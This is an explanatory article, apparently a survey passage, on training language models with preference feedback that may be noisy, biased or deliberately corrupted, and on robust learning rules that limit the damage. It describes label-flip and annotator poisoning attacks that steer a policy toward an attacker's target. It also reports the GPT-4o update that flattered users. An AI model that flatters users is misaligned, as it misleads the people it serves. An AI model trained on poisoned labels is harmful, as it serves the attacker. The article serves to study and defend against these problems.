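# Training AI Models on Feedback That May Be Compromised: Robust Learning, Abstention and Escalation

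## How feedback trains a model, and how feedback goes bad

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. It accounts for much of the change from a model that merely continues text to a chat assistant. The method depends on sound judgements, but judgements are often unsound because raters get tired, share blind spots, and occasionally have a reason to lie. Developers see only the recorded votes, in which a careless or dishonest vote looks the same as an honest one. They would like an oversight pipeline (the whole chain from collecting judgements to updating the model on them) that loses quality gradually as its feedback worsens, instead of failing suddenly or without anyone noticing.

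### From votes to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers take a language model that can already predict text and fine-tune it on good answers, usually written by people. Then they collect preference labels, for which a rater, human or AI, compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. In one example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may be out of date, and the user prefers the longer answer. The developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the policy, the model they want, to write responses that score well.

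A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, usually links votes to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.85 gives 70%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If 70% of raters chose A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only gaps matter, since adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The reward model is typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, which lets it score responses that no rater has seen.

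Training the policy on the score alone tends to go wrong, because an imperfect reward model has weaknesses and the policy can end up exploiting them. So developers subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is normally the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When τ is small, small differences in score change the probabilities a lot.

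Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same vote formula to the policy's own probabilities, and bad labels enter it just as easily. The process also usually runs more than once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so they can correct earlier errors but may also let in more bad feedback.

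### Four kinds of bad feedback

Random slips are the most ordinary kind. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration of the pipeline, raters who understood the task in similar ways and tried to be consistent still often disagreed, especially over pairs of similar outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that two raters comparing summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every pair had one right answer, and all raters slipped independently at the same rate, each would get about 17% of pairs wrong. That is within the 5% to 20% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for most real annotation noise.

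Under the same crude assumption, a majority vote of three raters would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The measured figure was 77%, up from 72% for one rater. So collecting several labels does reduce the effect of slips, though the summarisation team usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Researchers on that project agreed with each other between 65% and 80% of the time when they judged alone, and about 95% of the time after discussing the cases. The increase may be partly politeness, but it suggests that many disagreements were oversights.

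Collecting repeated ratings does not correct shared bias, where most raters err in the same direction. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, but the trial asked the same sort of people whether they liked the answers, so it was likely to share their bias. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Using AI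 raters does not necessarily solve this problem, since their labels may carry the biases of the model doing the judging.

Deliberate flipping is rarer and can do more damage per label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the example of malicious annotators who mark hate speech as desirable, so that a content-moderation system learns to let it through. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who adds no records but flips existing labels to steer the policy towards a chosen target. For the simplified policies they analyse, a flip shifts the training update in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features, so flipping the label on two very different responses moves the model much further than flipping it on two similar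 ones. A competent attacker would therefore avoid similar pairs, where tired raters tend to make mistakes. Whether a flip is accidental or deliberate, its probability depends on the content of the pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes in its model of distracted raters and tampered records.

The remaining kind can occur without a bad rater. A reward model's scores are most reliable on responses like those it was fitted to, and training moves the policy away from those responses toward higher scores. Underrating an unfamiliar response has little effect, because training doesn't push the policy to produce it, but if the reward model overrates one, training is likely to find it and make the policy produce it often. This is partly why the KL penalty exists, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a way of keeping the policy out of regions where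 the reward model is unreliable.

### Measuring contamination

To compare defences, researchers need a number for how bad the feedback is. The usual one comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 proposed treating observed data as a mixture:

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here P is the honest process, including its ordinary randomness, Q can be anything, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of feedback that comes from Q. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) applies the mixture to data such as questionnaire answers, where Q might stand for careless respondents or bots. It keeps ε below one half because above that, the data alone would not show which of P and Q was the honest process. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger version for preference labels, in which the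 attacker reads the whole dataset before rewriting up to a fraction ε of the records, and can change responses as well as votes.

Work on random noise often uses the same letter for the chance that a label flips. The two scales differ by a factor of two, because flipping each label with probability 10% has the same effect as replacing 20% of the labels with coin tosses. A flip rate of 50% therefore leaves pure noise.

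When feedback arrives during training, it is often more convenient to measure corruption as a total than as a fraction. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, add up how much an adversary alters the rewards over a whole run and call the total C, the corruption budget. For preference labels, C is the number of reversed labels, and Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow at most C of them over K comparisons. With a fixed budget, the corrupted fraction shrinks as the run gets longer. For example, 200 reversed labels are 20% of 1,000 labels but 0.2% of 100,000.

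Both measures miss some sources of error. A bias that honest raters share is part of P, so the reward model can learn it even when ε is zero. A reward model can also make errors on unfamiliar responses even when every label is clean.

### What graceful degradation means

For any training method, we can plot the worst possible loss against ε. Statisticians have long drawn a similar graph, the maxbias curve, which *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) defines as the largest bias that each fraction of contamination can cause. In *Maximum Bias Curves for Robust Regression with Non-Elliptical Regressors*, Berrendero and Zamar (2001) take two quantities from this curve: the slope at zero, which measures how much harm the first few bad records do, and the breakdown point, which is the contamination fraction at which the error can become arbitrarily large.

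A maxbias curve normally starts at zero, because it ignores sampling error and assumes a method that gets clean data right in the long run. A defended training pipeline may not start there, so the height of its loss curve at ε = 0 matters too. Yang and colleagues split the error of their defences into a part that the defence causes even on clean labels and a part that the surviving flips cause. Ni and Lai similarly split their upper bound on regret, the total reward lost over a run compared with always choosing the best action. In the ordinary case where only average reward matters, the bound has a clean part that grows like √K and a corruption part that grows like C. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the two parts are equal at C = √K. With 10,000 comparisons, that is 100 flips, so corrupting 1% of the labels is enough to double the bound.

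A method degrades gracefully if it gets near-best results on clean feedback and its loss grows slowly, without a sudden jump, as ε or C rises. Estimating the centre of a set of numbers is a simple example. The average is excellent on clean, normally distributed data, but a single extreme value can shift it by any amount, so its breakdown point is zero and its curve is brittle. Always giving the same guess is immune to contamination but nearly always wrong, which produces an over-cautious curve that starts high and stays flat. The median degrades gracefully. By Huber's formula, which Berrendero and Zamar restate, 10% contamination can shift it by at most 0.14 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32 and 40% by 0.97, and it fails only at 50%. However, on clean normal data it needs about 57% more observations than the average for the same precision.

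Training methods can also be brittle or overcautious. Lykouris and colleagues study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and observe only the reward of the option they chose. The classic ones decide largely on a short early phase, so an adversary who corrupts that phase can make them permanently discard the best option. Yang and colleagues' simplest defence can be too cautious, because it drops the K comparisons that could do the most harm if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. If K is high and the labels were clean, training loses the pairs whose responses differ most, which by Liu and colleagues' account are often among the most informative.

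### A pair of responses with compromised raters

Suppose honest raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, but 20% of all raters are compromised and always vote for B. A's share of the vote falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, which is also what honest raters with a weaker preference for A would produce. If a fraction ε of raters is compromised, A's share is 0.7 × (1 − ε), so B wins the majority when more than 2/7 of raters (about 28.6%) are compromised.

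The next table shows how these votes pass through an undefended pipeline, assuming that A and B are the only possible responses, that the reference model gives them equally often, and that τ is 0.1.

| Compromised raters | Votes for A | Fitted reward gap | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
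| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

As contamination rises, A's share of the votes falls in a straight line, but the policy's rate of giving A barely changes at first and then collapses. Anyone watching only the policy's answers would see almost nothing wrong at 10% contamination. Raising τ to 1 removes the sudden drop, because the policy then gives A exactly as often as raters vote for it. The penalty that keeps the policy near its reference is therefore also a crude protection against bad labels, but at τ = 1 the policy gives the worse response 30% of the time even when every rater is honest.

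*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a breakdown point as the smallest fraction of the data that someone must change to move a result by a chosen amount. This suits a vote share better than the strict definition does, because a vote share can never be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. Here the chosen amount is 20 points, from 70% for A to an even split. If compromised raters always vote for B, it takes 2/7 of the raters to move the result that far, since 30% of them would have voted for B honestly. An attacker who can read the votes first would reverse only votes for A, and would need 20% of the total, or C = 200 in 1,000. Random errors have much less effect, since reversing 20% of the votes at random still leaves A with 62%, and no random flip rate below one half changes the winner.

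Researchers have proposed three ways to make a model's performance decline more gradually as its feedback gets worse. Robust learning rules change how training uses the labels, to limit how far a minority of bad ones can move the result. Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty let training give a doubtful judgement less weight, or abstain by leaving it out entirely. Escalation sends doubtful cases to a trusted reviewer, either a person or a model, whose judgements cost more and are more reliable but can still be wrong.

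## The case for learning rules that tolerate bad labels

A robust learning rule limits the harm from bad labels whoever produced them, so developers don't have to find the people responsible or pay someone to check every case. It usually adds little computation, and it can come with a proof that covers every attack up to a given size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The simplest setting is a fixed dataset, which developers finish collecting before training starts.

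### Why the median needs no estimate of ε

Suppose ten raters score a response out of ten, and give it 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The mean and the median are both 7. If an attacker replaces two of the sevens with zeros, the mean falls to 5.6 but the median stays at 7. If the form also accepted −100, the same two entries could lower the mean to −14.4, and the median would still be 7. Four zeros lower the median only to 6. A fifth lowers it to 3, because one of the two middle values is then a number the attacker chose.

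The median uses only the rank of each rating, not how extreme it is. With n honest ratings from a normal distribution, chance moves the median by about 1.25/√n standard deviations. If a fraction ε of ratings is bad and all of it lies on one side, the median shifts past roughly ε/2 of the honest ratings, which adds an error of about 1.25ε when ε is small. The total error is of order 1/√n + ε, and computing the median doesn't require knowing ε. With 100 ratings and 10% contamination, the two parts are about equal. With 10,000 ratings, the chance part falls tenfold but the contamination part stays the same, so collecting more feedback of the same quality helps little.

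*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) proves an error of this order for ε below one quarter. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), no method can achieve a better rate when ε is below one fifth. Beyond that, the median's error bound grows slowly, like √ln(e/(1 − 2ε)), so going from 25% contamination to 49% raises it by only about 70%. The size of the median's error cannot be read from the median itself, and determining it is a harder problem.

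Many other robust methods do need ε. A trimmed mean, for instance, discards a fixed share of the most extreme values, and someone has to set that share. A technique named after the statistician Oleg Lepski removes this requirement. It runs the estimator once for each of several guesses at ε, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Each run gives an estimate and a margin of error, which is valid if the guess is at least as high as the true ε. The method then picks the lowest guess whose range shares a value with the ranges of all higher guesses. Suppose the results are 5.9 ± 0.2, 6.8 ± 0.3, 7.1 ± 0.5 and 7.0 ± 1.0. The ranges for 10%, 20% and 40% all include the values from 6.6 to 7.1, but the range for 5% stops at 6.1. The method therefore picks 10%, and the answer is 6.8.

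This works because every guess that is high enough has a range containing the right answer, so those ranges always overlap. The method therefore never picks a higher guess than necessary, and the range for the guess it picks overlaps the range for the true ε. The margins add up to an error at most about three times what someone who knew ε could have guaranteed. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) reports this factor for normal data with many dimensions.

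Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general way to convert any robust estimator that needs a tight bound on the corruption level ε into one that needs no bound and has essentially the same accuracy. Lepski's method is still in use, for example in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025). In practice, a wrong guess at the corruption level may not matter much. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators performed almost the same at every assumed level, but one got worse when the assumed level was too low.

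### Why votes need a model that connects them

A false rating can stand out because it is far from the others. A vote has only two possible values, so a false one looks the same as an honest vote for the same response. In the earlier example, where compromised raters turned a 70% preference into 56%, no rule that uses only the votes on that pair can recover the 70%, because those votes show only how many raters chose each response.

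Votes on related pairs can be checked against each other. Suppose raters compare four responses, A, B, C and D, in all six pairings. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps in score have to add up. If A leads B by 0.85 and B leads C by 0.85, then A leads C by 1.7, and honest raters should choose A over C about 85% of the time. If the recorded share is 40%, at least one of the three vote shares is wrong, but these three shares alone aren't enough to tell which. The comparisons with D make it possible to tell. If an attacker has corrupted only the A–C votes, the gaps fail to add up in the trios ABC and ACD but still add up in ABD and BCD, and A–C is the only pair that the two failing trios share.

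Real preference data seldom include every pairing, and most comparisons concern different prompts. The comparisons are connected because one set of model parameters has to fit all the labels. *RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes robot policies on human preferences, treats each comparison as dividing the space of possible policies in two and ruling out one side. The right policy is consistent with every correct label, but a false label can rule it out. A robust rule therefore has to leave some labels unsatisfied, and the only evidence about which ones comes from the other labels.

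The protection assumes that one model fits the honest labels reasonably well and that the false labels don't form a consistent pattern. The second assumption would fail if every attacker rewarded mentions of the same product, because their labels would then be consistent with each other.

### Dropping the least likely labels

Mandal and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with proofs. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, and they learn the weights by trimmed maximum likelihood. The weights start at zero, and each round keeps the (1 − ε)N labels that are most probable under the current weights and refits the weights to those labels. With 1,000 labels and ε = 5%, each round leaves out 50. If the recorded winner scores 3 points below the loser, the label has a probability of about 5% and is among the first to be dropped. A dropped label can return in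 a later round if the new weights make it probable enough. The procedure stops when a round improves the fit by less than ε².

Finding the best subset is too hard in general, but the proof only requires a point where neither step helps much. The attacker may have rewritten responses as well as votes, so the procedure first rescales the features using a robust estimate of their spread and filters out extreme pairs.

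Some bad labels will survive the trimming, so when the data cover the feature space unevenly, Mandal and colleagues build a confidence set instead of relying on a single fit. The set contains every setting of the weights that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The margin that counts as "nearly" includes the term 6εH√d, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode (one, for a model that gives a single answer). This term does not shrink with more data, so the set stays wide as long as ε is above zero. They then choose a pessimistic policy, the one that does best when each policy is judged by the least favourable reward in the set. A policy therefore gains little by favouring responses that score well under only some of the plausible rewards. This guards against the usual failure in which training reinforces responses that the reward model overrates.

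How much the policy can lose depends on ε and on which responses the dataset covers:

| What the comparisons must cover | How the bound on the loss grows | Effect of cutting ε from 16% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | Almost in proportion to ε | About 7 times smaller |
| The directions that matter for the target policy | Like ε^(1/4), for small ε | 2 times smaller |
| The same, plus a condition on the target policy's average features | Like √ε | 4 times smaller |

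None of these curves jumps, but the last two rise steeply near zero corruption. Under the fourth-root bound, 1% corruption already allows half as much loss as 16% does. Only the full-coverage bound rises slowly at first, as graceful degradation requires, and Mandal and colleagues call full coverage a strong assumption.

The bounds also describe how the loss grows much better than how large it is. The √ε bound contains the factor d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. For a language model with 4,096 features, one step and ε = 1%, the bound is about 26,000 before the remaining constants, but scores in this setting can only lie between −64 and 64. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

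Finally, the procedure needs ε as an input. Lepski's method might remove that requirement, but it needs a margin of error for each guess. Here, those margins depend on how well the data cover the target policy, which a developer would not normally know.

### A separate correction for each label

Bukharin and colleagues leave every label in the dataset. Their method, R³M, gives each label its own correction δ, and models the chance of the recorded vote as

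P(winner beats loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ).

A penalty of λ|δ| keeps most of the corrections at zero. Given the current scores, the best correction has a simple formula:

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser))).

At λ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so only labels that contradict the current scores get a correction, just large enough to cancel the contradiction. This caps each label's influence on the fit. In an ordinary fit, a label whose winner scores 3 points below its loser has 95% of the maximum influence. R³M limits it to λ, or 50%. Unlike labels removed by a trimming rule, these labels can still change the scores if enough of them contradict the scores in the same way. The extra computation is negligible.

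Bukharin and colleagues also prove that, with s corrupted labels out of n, the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where m is the number of rewards to learn. This is the same order as with clean data as long as s is no larger than m. However, the proof averages the loss over n labels and uses a penalty of 1/n, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. A penalty this high makes the best correction zero for every label. The bound therefore applies to ordinary fitting with bounded errors, and evidence that the corrections help has to come from experiments.

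R³M's results are mostly encouraging. On three simulated robots, with three kinds of labeling error at three levels each, it beat the standard method in 26 of 27 settings. In one of these, where raters erred mostly on close calls, a four-legged robot reached 85% of the return it would get with the true reward, compared with 67% for the standard method. Flipping the labels on the clearest pairs did much more damage. With 12.5% of labels flipped, the same robot still reached 82% with R³M and 75% without it, but with 25% flipped, its return collapsed to 26% and 21%.

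The language experiments used Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model, and the original human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. With 800 test prompts, chance could account for some of each gain. R³M gave non-zero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and Claude's choices matched these labels less often than the rest. This suggests that R³M identifies mistaken labels, or at least labels that another model would have assigned differently.

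### Robust versions of direct preference optimisation

Most recent work modifies the DPO loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from labels that flip at random with the same probability q. Their loss, called rDPO, is

((1 − q) × loss(recorded label) − q × loss(reversed label)) / (1 − 2q).

Suppose the loss is a for the true label and b for its reverse, and q = 0.2. When the recorded label is right, which happens 80% of the time, the formula gives (0.8a − 0.2b)/0.6. When it is wrong, the formula gives (0.8b − 0.2a)/0.6. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is exactly a, the loss on clean data. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the two weighted losses where rDPO subtracts one from the other, which makes the model less confident but does not remove the bias.

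When a fraction q of the labels is flipped, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

In the main test by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score. With 40% of 10,000 training labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, conservative DPO 0.83, and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, rDPO improved Llama-2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. The theory assumes the flip rate q is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

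rDPO suits random slips much better than biased or hostile labels. It can restore the strength of a preference that random flips have weakened, but it can't change which response has the majority. It also makes every label pull harder, including the false ones. That is harmless on average if the flips are random, but helpful to an attacker who chooses them.

*When Human Preferences Flip* tests the case where the chance of a flipped label varies from pair to pair. Its method, FA-DPO, trains a small model to estimate that chance from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is and the gap between the policy's scores for them. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. A label with an estimated 50% chance of being wrong has no effect, and one above 50% is treated as a preference for the other response. The next table shows the percentage of clean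 test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

Against flips of this kind, rDPO's accuracy fell below chance, while FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% flips, FA-DPO ranked 79% of pairs correctly and DPO 65%. The test favours FA-DPO, though, because the researchers generated the flips with the same type of model that FA-DPO uses to estimate them. They made the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. The win rates on UltraFeedback also show a less clear pattern than the accuracy figures. With Pythia-1B, even ordinary DPO's win rate fell only from 67% with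 no added flips to 64% with 40%.

Two other methods also treat labels individually. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or really a tie. Its rationale is that uniform corrections ignore differences between pairs, and that discarding suspicious pairs loses information that relabelling could recover. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses penalised weights on the labels.

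All of these estimates depend on the labels, so an attacker who can influence the fit can also influence the estimates. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking pairs before training, using only the two responses in each pair to judge how much harm a flipped label could do. Their simplest defence, Trim-K, drops the K highest-ranked pairs, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight. In their experiments, Soft-Trim-K gave the highest-ranked pair about 9% of its normal weight, and the weight rose smoothly to its full value at the cut-off. For any attack of up to K flips, they bound how far the training update can be from the one that clean labels would give. This guarantee does not hold if K is lower than the number of flipped labels.

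The test used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, and simple policies built on fixed text features. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, divergence from a policy trained on clean data was 0.155 with DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. An attacker steering towards a particular target policy was harder to stop. Trim-K with an added penalty on parameter changes gave 0.118, only slightly better than the 0.130 from the penalty alone. A worst-case guarantee that holds against both attacks can therefore be much more useful against one than the other.

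### Honest minorities

A rule that drops unlikely labels will also drop honest dissent. If 100 people vote honestly on one pair, 70 for A and 30 for B, trimming 10% of the votes removes ten for B and raises A's share from 70% to 78%. Trimming 30% removes every vote for B. Huber's mixture doesn't describe motives, so the contaminating part Q could equally be a group of saboteurs or a group of careful people with unusual taste. The minority may even be right, as with the few OpenAI testers who distrusted the flattering GPT-4o update. If their judgements had been a few labels among millions of user clicks, trimming would probably have removed them.

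Trimming can hardly make things worse for a minority that judges the same pairs as the majority, because ordinary training already overrides that minority. In the earlier example with τ = 0.1, a 70–30 split led the policy to give A almost every time. Trimming can do more harm when the unusual labels come from one group of users asking about their own dialect or profession. A flexible reward model could learn to treat those prompts differently, unless the trimming rule removes the labels first. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge a related effect in R³M, which treats data as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly. This improves the fit elsewhere but not at those points.

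A second reply is to choose a rule that ignores which side won the vote. Yang and colleagues' ranking stays the same if the vote is reversed, so Trim-K does not single out dissenters. But it removes everyone's votes on the pairs it drops, including pairs on which the minority had the most to contribute.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use repeated votes and rater identities to estimate each rater's reliability and the likely true preference together. They then reduce the weight of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on one dataset, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Contested pairs keep at least half of the maximum weight, so the weighting alone doesn't exclude any of them. However, the method also drops every pair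 it classifies as a tie, and it classified between 29% and 32% of pairs this way, compared with about 12% under simple vote counting. Some of those pairs are presumably ambiguous, but others may reflect firm disagreement between raters.

Huang and colleagues assume a single underlying preference for each pair, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Someone who consistently disagrees with the consensus will still tend to get a low reliability score. An overall win rate does not measure whether such people got worse answers as a result.

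Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, drop the assumption that preferences can be captured by a single score for each response. If three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. No set of scores can reproduce these results, and a trimming rule could only fit scores to them by treating honest votes as errors. Ahmed and colleagues instead treat alignment as a game and look for a policy that does well against any rival policy. In this example, the natural solution is to give each response a third of the time. They then let an adversary shift the vote shares within a fixed distance of the recorded ones, and optimise the policy for the worst case. This discourages the policy from always giving a response that leads by only 51 to 49.

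In a film-review task with several groups of raters, the robust policy beat the ordinary game-based one under most of the altered preferences tested. In summarisation, AI judges preferred it in five of six configurations. The method removes no labels, but someone still has to choose the distance, which determines how far to distrust the recorded votes.

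## The case for robust rules when feedback arrives during training

In a fixed dataset, a false label can distort the result but can't affect which other labels developers collect. But many pipelines collect labels during training, on responses that the current policy writes. A few dishonest labels early in training can then stop the policy from producing the best kind of response, and honest raters never correct the mistake because they no longer see such responses. A robust rule for this setting has to govern which responses the pipeline samples next as well as how it fits the labels.

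### Bandits, duels and regret

The simplest model is the bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses one of k options in each of T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm has to try every option to learn its average reward, but each time it tries an inferior option, its regret grows by the gap between that option's average reward and the best option's.

Active arm elimination, a classic method, tries the options in turn and permanently drops any option whose average reward is below another's by more than their two margins of error combined. In a run of T rounds, each margin is about √(ln T / n) after n tries of that option. Suppose two options succeed 70% and 50% of the time, and T is a million. With honest feedback, the method drops the worse option after about 1,400 tries of each, for a total regret of about 280. If an attacker instead turns every success of the better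 option into a failure, the method drops that option after about 220 tries. The attacker has to alter only about 155 rewards, or 0.016% of the run. The method then loses 0.2 per round for the rest of the run, almost 200,000 in total.

Preference labels fit a variant of the bandit problem called the dueling bandit, in which the algorithm picks two options and observes only which one wins. In the contextual version, each round starts with a context, such as a user's prompt, and the options are possible responses. A response's chance of winning depends on the gap in reward between the two, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) counts regret for both responses, so pairing an excellent response with a poor one adds regret even when the label is informative.

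### Slow copies that little corruption reaches

A total corruption of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so one fix is to widen every margin of error by that amount. This works if developers know an upper limit on C, but it raises regret even when nobody attacks. In the example, allowing for C = 1,000 delays the elimination to about 14,500 tries of each option and raises the regret on clean feedback from about 280 to about 2,900.

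Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this loss by running two copies of the method. The fast copy uses nearly ordinary margins and handles most rounds, while the slow copy runs in a random 1/C of rounds. The attacker has to alter rewards before the random draw, so the slow copy receives only about 1/C of the corruption, or roughly one altered reward. Its eliminations are therefore reliable, and the algorithm applies them to the fast copy too. If the fast copy has dropped the best option, it eventually runs out of options, and the algorithm then plays one that the slow copy has kept.

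When the number of altered rewards, C, is unknown, the method uses about log₂ T copies of the learner, called layers, where T is the number of rounds. In each round, it runs layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A million rounds need 20 layers. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one altered reward. When a layer drops an option, all layers that run more often drop it too, so the first layer that runs rarely enough to withstand the altered rewards corrects those layers without anyone having to identify it.

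The drawback is that a layer running once in C rounds takes C times as long to drop a bad option, and the faster layers may play that option in the meantime. Corruption therefore multiplies the regret. If C is 100 in the example, the first safe layer runs once in 128 rounds and must try each option at least 1,400 times. Dropping the bad option can then take over 350,000 rounds and add about 70,000 to the regret. If C is 1,000, the run may end before a safe layer drops the bad option.

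### From a multiplied cost to an added one

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents BARBAR, an algorithm that never permanently drops an option. BARBAR divides the run into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, it estimates how far each option lags behind the best, using only rewards from the previous epoch. An option that seems to lag by Δ gets a number of tries proportional to 1/Δ², so even options that seem bad always get a few tries.

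Forgetting old rewards limits the damage. If an attacker makes C alterations in an epoch of N rounds, the estimated averages shift by at most about 2C/N. The next epoch is at most 4k times as long, so an error of that size adds regret of at most order kC. The effect on later estimates shrinks about eightfold with each epoch, which is faster than the epochs normally grow. BARBAR's total regret is therefore the clean regret plus a term proportional to kC, rather than the clean regret multiplied by C.

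The difference is large on hard problems, where the options are nearly equal and the best algorithm has a clean regret of order √(kT). With ten options and a million rounds, this is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. BARBAR's bound is double its clean value at C = 316. The layered method's bound, k^1.5 × C√T, passes a million, the most any algorithm could lose, at about C = 32. Some extra loss is unavoidable, since Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with the best clean regret must lose on the order of C on some corrupted problems. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can avoid the extra factor k in BARBAR's bound in general.

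### Limiting the effect of a flipped label

A language model can write an enormous number of responses, so a bound that grows with the number of options is useless for it. Di and colleagues therefore assume, as Mandal and colleagues did for fixed datasets, that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features. Every comparison then provides information about the same d weights.

Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses. The algorithm keeps a matrix Σ that records how much it has learned in each direction of feature space, and uses it to compute the uncertainty of a new comparison:

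u = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

This number is high for a pair unlike any earlier one, and falls roughly like 1/√n after n similar comparisons. The label on the pair then gets the weight

w = min{1, α/u},

where α is a threshold that the developers set. The algorithm fits the scores by maximum likelihood, counting each label w times. It then picks the pair with the highest total estimated score plus a bonus proportional to u, so uncertain pairs also get tried.

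If α = 0.01, a label with u = 0.1 counts as a tenth of a label, and one with u = 0.01 or less counts in full. The first labels in any direction, which give an attacker the most leverage, therefore count least. The weight depends on the responses and not on the vote, so dissenting doesn't reduce a rater's influence, although it can with trimmed likelihood.

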